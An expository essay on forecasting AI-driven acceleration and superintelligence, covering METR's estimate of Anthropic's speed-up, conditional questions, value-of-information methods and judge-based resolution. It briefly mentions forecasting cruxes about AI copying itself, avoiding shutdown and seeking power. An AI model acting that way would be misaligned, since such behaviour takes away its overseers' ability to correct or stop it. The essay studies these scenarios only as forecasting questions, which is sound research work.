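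| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, the dates don't apply.

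One of their methods can be turned into rungs a few months apart. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that this is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to May 2028. On the way, uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. (Kokotajlo's own median is earlier than May 2028, partly because his full model lets the doubling time shrink.)

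Nobody knows the present uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic survey, employees' estimates averaged 4. With the same doubling time, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2029 if the uplift today is 1.2, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

In the laboratory version of the claim, the two-year period starts only when AI does both the coding and the rest of AI research, so an Automated Coder would not be enough to start it. Its arrival would make it more likely that the period starts before the 2030 deadline, but a forecaster could leave unchanged the probability that superintelligence follows within 24 months of that start.

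### Thresholds that commit a company to act

AI companies have defined capability levels in their safety policies and attached duties to them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined a "critical" level of AI self-improvement. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces each generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The first condition can give early warning, but the second can be met only after months of faster progress.

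Besides a firm threshold, Anthropic has published a looser ladder in *When AI builds itself*, which goes from chatbots to coding agents to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, is dated "20XX?" and has no test for when it begins.

The firm threshold is in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out, Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

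- The company observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Including expectations makes sense in a safety policy, since a company that waits until it can measure a doubling has lost the time it needed to prepare. But it makes the threshold harder to use in a forecasting question, because outsiders can't check what a company expects. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its US filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current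 models.

The question "Will Anthropic say in 2026 that it has met the threshold?" therefore resolves yes, but "Will Anthropic observe a doubling in 2026?" does not, at least according to what the company said in November. Four days before the amended filing, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### How METR estimated the speed-up

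Her conclusion relied on a METR investigation inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October. They studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's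 earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Including unreleased models changes the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic document gave an estimate of about 1.7, and that recent internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

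*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Whether this meets the second condition of Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only most of it. The first condition doesn't exactly match METR's measurement, because it concerns overall capabilities and uses a different baseline.

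The estimate also bears on *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario, although in August its authors judged that events were running behind it. Both could be right, because events can be behind the scenario on average and ahead of it on one rung. The two figures of 1.9 also measure different things. The estimate covers overall progress, which comes from computing power as well as software, while the scenario's figure covers only software research. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, software progress must have sped up by more than 1.9 times to raise the overall pace that much.

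Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything non-public, while METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Other researchers can redo the comparison of growth rates for the public scores, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, or its finding that no obvious bottleneck will stop progress from speeding up further. This matters more because METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

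The first rung for the two-year claim would rely on the same kind of investigation. If the uncertainty stayed in proportion, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2 would become 2.6 to 6 around an estimate of 4. The rung therefore has to be defined by the central estimate, with someone named to decide the outcome if the company redacts that estimate.

### How ladders fail

AI improves unevenly, so it can reach rungs in a different order from the one the ladder predicts. In *AI 2027*, AI masters coding before it matches the best researchers in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. But in the August update, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, while AI companies still needed human engineers. Halstead took this as a sign that full automation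 of coding was closer than he had thought. The results could equally mean that tasks with checkable answers leave out most of what research taste involves. A ladder writer can avoid some of this trouble by specifying an order only where one step depends on another.

A rung can also turn out to be too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, because it considered such problems a useful indicator of AI's ability to improve AI. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, by solving five of 15 problems, each worth almost seven points. The experts had underestimated progress on the benchmark, but five programming problems are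 weak evidence that AI research itself was years ahead of schedule.

Some of the most important indicators are visible only inside a company. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and note that competing laboratories have little reason to share it. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the report's private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

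An outside observer following the ladder in August would have marked this rung as not yet reached. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even access to a company's evidence may not be enough to determine whether a rung has been reached. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

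The last failure comes from writing a ladder around one story. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Lifland said that detail gives readers something definite to dispute but makes a scenario less likely to come true. For example, AI 2027 had to give its AI particular goals, and he recalled that the authors had thought the goals they chose were perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

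Choosing the most likely event at every step can produce an unlikely future. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises.

A forecaster can guard against this by writing a second ladder for a story in which the claim fails. For the two-year claim, AI might pass the research test and then run short of computing power for its experiments. The first rung would be that six months after the test, most proposed experiments are held up by a lack of chips. The second would be that a year after the test, the company is improving its models no faster than before the test. Each would lower the forecast, and evaluators inside the company could check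 both long before the 24 months were over.

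## Writing conditional questions and picking the most informative

Most of the probabilities in the ladder for the two-year claim were conditional. The 40% on the last rung, for example, was the chance that the claim comes true if AI reaches the first two rungs on time. The claim is also conditional, since it is about what will happen once AI can do AI research. With a conditional question, forecasters estimate such a probability directly, so two people can compare what they expect to follow from an event even if they disagree about whether it will happen. Forecasters can also use conditional forecasts to find which near-term questions are most informative about a distant outcome, and so worth writing.

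### Scoring a forecast that contains an "if"

A conditional question on Metaculus pairs a parent question, which sets the condition, with a child question about the outcome. Forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one for each answer to the parent. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing reaches a 5% market share by March 2024. The child is whether Alphabet, which owns Google, has a market value below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave that a 56% chance if Bing reached 5%. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecasts for the condition that didn't occur and later scores the others. Metaculus planned about 60 such questions over 14 months for its *Conditional Cup* (2023).

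The two-year question has only one branch, because it is annulled if no AI system passes the research test by the end of 2030.

Annulment doesn't spoil the incentive to be honest. Call the condition *c* and the outcome *U*, and write P(U|c) for the forecaster's probability of *U* if *c* happens. If she reports *q*, her expected Brier score is

P(c) × [(*q* − P(U|c))² + P(U|c)(1 − P(U|c))].

Multiplying by P(c) shrinks the whole penalty but doesn't change where it is smallest, so the forecaster still does best by reporting P(U|c). A low P(c) does give her less reason to work hard, because if the condition has a 2% chance, the platform will annul her forecast 49 times out of 50.

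Prediction markets annul conditional bets by refunding them. In Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, someone who buys a conditional contract for 12 cents gets the 12 cents back if the condition fails. If the condition is met, the contract pays $1 or nothing, depending on the outcome. In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson builds the same bet from simpler contracts. One pays $1 if the United States moves troops, and another pays $1 if it moves troops and there is a war. When these trade at 40 cents and 10 cents, traders think there is a 25% chance (10/40) of war if the troops move.

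A forecaster's conditional and unconditional probabilities also have to fit together:

P(U) = P(c)P(U|c) + P(not c)P(U|not c).

Her overall forecast is the weighted average of the two branches, as it was on the ladder. Suppose she gives an AI catastrophe this century a 5% chance, a certain warning sign by 2030 a 20% chance, and the catastrophe a 15% chance if the sign appears. Her forecast if it doesn't appear must then be (0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15)/0.8 = 2.5%. If she had said 30% instead of 15%, the warning-sign branch alone would contribute 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, more than her total of 5%. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Conditional Trees* (2024) that the forecasters they surveyed often made this mistake at first.

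The check can also improve the overall forecast. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance without much thought. She then estimates the chance of a related event, and the chance of the original event if the related one does or doesn't happen. These estimates imply 13%, so she has to decide which number she believes.

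### Why a condition is not a cause

Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system in which a government would adopt a policy if traders in conditional markets expected a better outcome with it than without it. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, objected that such a market would also rate people who read Dynomight as more charming and good-looking than people who don't, though reading the blog does not make anyone charming. A conditional forecast describes what to expect if you learn that the condition holds, which may differ from what would happen if you made it hold.

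The difference can reverse the advice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe. Congress will find out which before it votes on a licensing law, but forecasters don't know yet. The law would halve the risk of catastrophe in either case.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 80% | 10% |
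| Chance of catastrophe with the law | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 20% | 2% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would give catastrophe a 7% chance if the law passes and about a 3% chance if it doesn't. The law seems to more than double the risk because Congress usually passes it when AI is dangerous. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point with an imaginary market on the 2016 US election. If Kim Jong Un's hold on power affected both Hillary Clinton's chance of winning and the chance of a nuclear attack, traders would correctly link her victory to an attack, even though her winning would not cause one.

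Hanson accepts that this happens. His post *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, uses the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive to distinguish what a decision would cause from what traders expect given the decision. But he thinks the problem can be fixed, and titled his reply to Dynomight *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. In the licensing law example, the bias exists only because Congress knows something that forecasters don't. If forecasters also knew that AI was dangerous, they would forecast 10% with the law and 20% without it, and the market would be a good guide to the decision.

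Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. If a coin toss decided whether the law passed, the forecasts would be 2.8% with it and 5.6% without it, and the difference would be the law's true effect. No legislature would agree to that, so Hanson suggested instead randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the system would otherwise have adopted. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether the market would then have to be conditional on the decision having been random.

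If rejections by Congress and by lottery are counted together, the forecast risk without the law rises only from 2.9% to 3.1%. The risk with the law is 7%, so the law still looks harmful. A separate market for cases in which Congress passed the law and a lottery struck it down would show a 14% risk, which is the right figure to compare with the 7%. But this case would arise only 1.2% of the time, so traders would nearly always get their money back and would have little reason to study the question. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the flaw isn't minor, and that futarchy confuses ordinary prediction markets, which don't affect the events they are about, with markets that do.

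For forecasts about superintelligence, the dispute over remedies matters less than the flaw, because nobody can randomize when AI becomes able to do AI research. The two-year question therefore can't show whether superintelligence follows *because* AI does the research. If intelligence turns out to be easier to build than people thought, AI would pass the research test early and superintelligence would come soon afterwards, even if the automated researchers contributed little. The claim would resolve as true, but that wouldn't show that banning automated research would prevent superintelligence.

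### What forecasters expect to follow from faster progress

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on a question close to the two-year claim. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed, and what would happen to the world if it did.

The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. It is hard to tell when two very different models perform equally well, so the definition relies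 on a hypothetical panel of experts who compare the models' economic value.

| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Participants would have learned little from seeing AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this to happen by 2027. METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete on the month-long projects "resolves most of their disagreement" about acceleration.

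That is true only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups thought AI had a 30% chance of succeeding. To be coherent, the superforecasters would have to drop to about 4% if it failed, while the experts would stay near 20%. The gap between them would widen from 12 percentage points to 16. The size of this effect is uncertain because medians don't have to obey the coherence formula exactly, but when one result of a test would bring people's forecasts closer together, the opposite result will often push them further apart.

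The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to society. The study asked about four extreme events, using measures such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the superforecasters' forecasts remained very low. Their written reasons suggest that they were partly answering different questions, because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. Conditional questions therefore need resolution criteria for the condition as well as the outcome.

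The medians are fragile because they come from only 18 participants, some of whose estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. They also predate METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate doesn't measure effective compute, but most participants would probably give a higher number today.

A much larger study tested whether people who accept the same condition agree about its economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants assigned probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

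- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days.

Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They also forecast the US economy, both overall and assuming a given scenario comes true.

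| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 75% | 80% |

The growth forecasts for 2025–2029 pass the coherence check. Economists' median forecasts were 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one. The medians for all three scenarios, weighted by each scenario's probability, average 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast.

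Economists expected AI that outperforms people at most tasks to add about one percentage point to growth. People who work on AI expected growth of 5.3% a year from 2045 to 2049 if progress is rapid, and typically gave growth above 9.3% only a one-in-ten chance. These figures are all far below 19% a year, the rate at which world output would double in four years. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

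These forecasts also don't isolate the effect of AI. By comparing the rapid and slow scenarios, Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in labor force participation under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs. They warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap between the scenarios is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

In economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, about 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from different expectations about the same scenario, and only 0.3% from different views on how likely rapid AI progress is. If this breakdown is right, a question about AI capabilities would do little to settle arguments about the economy. But the calculation treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so an economist who expects slow progress and another who expects moderate progress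 appear to disagree only about economics. Two people may also imagine quite different machines when they read "rapid". The 0.3% is therefore probably too low, though it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

### Measuring how much an answer would teach

Participants in METR's pilot learned little from the day-long tasks because they already expected AI to do well on them. Value of information (VOI) expresses this as a number. The distant outcome a forecaster cares about is the ultimate question, *U*, and a nearer question that might change her mind about it is a crux, *c*. VOI is how much she expects the answer to the crux to move her forecast:

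VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U)).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no question it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

It is zero if *p* equals *q*, and grows faster as they move apart. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit.

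A forecaster gives catastrophe a 5% chance and the warning sign a 20% chance. If the sign appears, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 15%, a divergence of 0.101 bits. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 2.5%, a divergence of 0.012 bits. The value of information (VOI) is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.012 ≈ 0.030 bits.

That number means little until you know how much there was to learn. The most informative thing anyone could tell her is whether the catastrophe will happen. The value of knowing this is the entropy of *U*,

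−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits.

The warning sign is worth about 10% of that maximum. Expressing VOI as a share of the maximum also makes it comparable across people, since someone who is already nearly certain can't learn many bits from anything.

A dramatic event can be a poor crux. If the warning sign would still triple her forecast but had only a 1% chance of appearing, it would be worth about 0.4% of the maximum. The best cruxes are ones that she is unsure about and that would change her mind. (Anyone who repeats the calculation should check the logarithm. The sample code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* uses base 10 but labels the result as bits, which makes it about 3.3 times too small. The share of the maximum is the same in any base.)

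### From 24 interviews to 75 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute used VOI to test a method for finding good cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues call the method conditional trees, because it produces a diagram in which each event branches into the ways it could turn out. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The work ran from May 2022 to October 2023:

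1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question, then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 that would raise it a lot. They repeated this for two later dates, usually assuming that the earlier event had happened. Anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions would win $1,000.
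2. A separate team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, though it didn't finish writing rules for all of them. Few experts have practice in writing resolution criteria, so this saved their time for what they knew.
3. Eight superforecasters gave snap forecasts on the questions, at about a minute each. Five people who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts and picked the questions they thought the experts would value.
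4. The researchers kept 11 of the questions, mostly ones with high scores, and added the most popular AI questions on Metaculus for comparison.
5. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts each answered a random selection of three or six.
6. In a later survey, superforecasters rated eight more popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold and two more from the interviews.

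The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at 17%, so the two groups started far apart.

| Question | Share of maximum VOI, superforecasters | Share of maximum VOI, experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or similar | 3.55% | 1.26% |
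| By 2050, developers have to shut down a costly AI that was seeking power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, virologists agree that a pathogen able to threaten extinction will be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that passes tests of both ability and alignment | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2029, a computer wins Kurzweil's bet with Kapor (from Metaculus) | 0.27% | 0.15% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as the popular ones from the platforms (*p* = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Harms caused by AI were the subject of 20% of the interview questions and 7% of the platform questions, while the platforms had more questions about AI capabilities and investment. People on the platforms choose questions because they are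 interesting or important in themselves, so it isn't surprising that few of them are informative about extinction.

The factor of nine depends partly on one superforecaster, who gave the question about bank accounts and elections a 0.5% chance but said that a yes would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question was worth 25% of the maximum for that person and averaged about 0.5% for the other seven. Without that answer, the ratio for 2030 would be about six. The top question, on a million deaths, also ranks first because of one strong opinion, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

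The interview and platform questions also differed in how they were selected. Most of the interview questions had passed a filter for high VOI, in which the same superforecasters took part, while the researchers chose the platform questions by popularity. To check the filter, they included two interview questions drawn at random from those that had scored poorly. One of them, on AI making purchases by itself, had a VOI of 0.02% of the maximum for the superforecasters, less than most of the platform questions. The interviews produced some very good cruxes, but the filter may be what identified them.

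The filter worked much worse for the experts. The purchasing question came second among their questions for 2030, although their stand-ins had also ranked it low. Forecasts made in a minute and guesses about what someone else would find informative may both be unreliable.

The method also takes a lot of work. The project required more than 20 interviews with busy people, and the experts were less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. Language models might do some of this work. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a test at a 2023 forecasting conference. Half the room wrote cruxes for questions such as how common same-sex marriage will be in 2050. The other half rated a mix of these and cruxes from a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained for the purpose, without knowing which came from the model. On average, they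 rated the model's cruxes as more informative. The test was tiny, but current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5.

A deeper problem is that VOI measures what people say would change their minds. When seven of the superforecasters worked through every combination of four leading questions, their average forecast of extinction risk was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their forecasts, perhaps because of events in the months between or the exercise itself. Nobody can score the ultimate question before 2100. The institute has since posted it on Metaculus as part of *Conditional Trees* (2024), with four of the cruxes and a conditional pair for each.

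Researchers can still check whether people update as they said they would by surveying the participants again once the questions for 2030 resolve. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this over a much shorter period in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology, and how those results would affect the risk from biological weapons. They then showed participants the results and repeated the survey. The models had helped less than most participants expected.

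### Why one answer rarely ends a disagreement

A question can teach both sides of an argument a great deal without bringing them closer. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much two forecasters expect a crux to reduce their disagreement. Let *D* be the sum of the two divergences between their forecasts, taken in each direction. Then

VOD = *D* now − [P(c) × *D* if *c* happens + P(not c) × *D* if it doesn't].

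The forecasters may disagree about P(c), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. We can treat the earlier forecaster as the skeptic and compare her with two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 20%.

| | Skeptic | Worrier who agrees about the crux | Worrier who expects the crux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crux | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk if it happens | 15% | 60% | 30% |
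| Risk if it doesn't | 2.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Risk overall | 5% | 20% | 20% |

The worrier who agrees with the skeptic about how likely the crux is would learn a lot from finding out whether it happens, 21% of the most she could learn. But she and the skeptic would both triple their forecasts if it happened and halve them if it didn't. The VOD is −0.07 bits, so they should expect to disagree about a fifth more afterwards. For the skeptic and the worrier who expects the crux, their odds on it of 1 to 4 and 1 to 1 give a compromise of 1 to 2, or a one-third chance. The VOD is then 0.17 bits, so they should expect to lose half of their initial disagreement.

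If two people give a crux the same probability, the coherence formula implies that the expected gap between their forecasts after it resolves, in percentage points, equals their current gap. To narrow the gap on average, they need a question to which they give different probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics read background material, debated and proposed cruxes. All the worried participants were experts on AI or related risks, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

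The two groups barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments were not what had moved them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's case well.

One of the best cruxes for 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Even so, participants could expect this question to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

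The two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were about alignment, meaning whether developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, while the skeptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Two topics that attract much of the public argument, progress on many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes for both groups. Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds.

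The dispute was largely about the period after powerful AI arrives. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the skeptics gave 30%. A question about when AI will match humans, or about the very long run, would have made the groups look as if they agreed. The two-year claim falls in the period when they differ most.

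### Cruxes for the two-year claim

Some candidate questions come from the ladder. Suppose a forecaster gives the claim a 17% chance on the day an AI system passes the research test, as in the version of the ladder that allowed for other routes. The numbers for the chip question are new, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Question | Months until the answer | Chance of yes | Claim if yes | Claim if no | Share of maximum VOI |
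|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a lack of chips hold up most proposed experiments? | 6 | 30% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Is a company improving its models four times as fast as in 2024 and 2025? | 8 | 60% | 25% | 5% | 9% |
| Has AI reached the first two rungs on time? | 16 | 30% | 40% | 7% | 16% |

The question about both rungs is the most informative, but VOI doesn't depend on when the answer comes. An answer after 16 months leaves only eight of the 24 months. A government that needed a year to prepare would do better to rely on the question about the pace of improvement, even though it would learn only about half as much.

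The table also doesn't show what that government's own actions would achieve. The claim has a 25% chance if research reaches four times the old pace and 5% if it doesn't, but a law that held research just below that pace would not necessarily cut the risk to 5%. The forecaster lowers her estimate after a slow eight months partly because slow progress suggests the remaining problems are hard. If a legal limit had caused the delay, she would have no such evidence.

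## Letting people decide the outcome when no measurement can

The draft question for the two-year claim already depends partly on human judgment. Judges choose the better result in each contest, and three named judges decide the answer if neither METR nor the UK AI Security Institute can run the contests. Other questions about superintelligence depend entirely on human judgment, because nobody has a test for what they describe. Forecasters use the term "intersubjective resolution" for settling a question or scoring a forecast by a group's judgment instead of an external measurement. Anyone who forecasts such a question has to predict both what will happen and how the judges will interpret it.

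### Judges and councils

The simplest arrangement is to name one judge. One of the 75 questions that McCaslin and colleagues wrote from their expert interviews uses a definition from Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Under this definition, an AI must outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or hacking. It must also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let it do. The question resolves yes if, by 2030, Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that such an AI exists. If he is unavailable, people who were researchers at Open Philanthropy in 2022 nominate a panel to decide.

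This works best when one person defined the term and has written about it at length, so that forecasters can study how that person uses it. But the question is now about Carlsmith's confidence, so the answer is no if he is 85% sure. His circumstances can also change. He moved to Anthropic in late 2025 and might have to rule on a model his employer built.

Other questions in the set rely on people to grade their own field. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who pioneered the study of the inner workings of neural networks, would say whether progress in that field had reached the 80th percentile of his expectations. Unless he wrote those expectations down at the start, he would have to reconstruct them years later. In another question, the leaders of six alignment organizations estimate how much alignment research, including their own, has reduced the chance that someone builds dangerous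 AI. They have an obvious reason to estimate high. One of the six, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in April 2024, four months before the question became public.

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had no fallback when its judge, a user called RemNi, deleted their account. RemNi had opened similar markets for years up to 2048, and others on superintelligence. The description loosely defined AGI as AI that can learn and solve problems about as broadly as a person can. A moderator, who disclosed a heavy bet against AGI in the next few years, suggested copying the rules of a market that uses a strict Turing test. Several traders called such tests useless. Some preferred to ask whether an AI could replace a remote worker, but one objected that this was too weak, because RemNi's description also requires learning quickly from experience. The moderator thought superintelligence would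 be easier to judge, since everyone would recognize "incomprehensible machine gods". Another trader replied that this was clearly not the definition in RemNi's markets. The dispute will matter for some of the later markets, though it mattered little for AGI before 2026, which was trading at about 1%.

Appointing judges from both sides of a dispute can help. The Manifold market about the mathematics olympiad resolves yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Yudkowsky had put the probability above 16% and Christiano below 8%, so an acknowledgment from Christiano would be convincing. But the rule also lets Yudkowsky settle the question alone. A stricter rule would require agreement from the person whose forecast looks worse given the answer, with a third person deciding if he refuses to concede.

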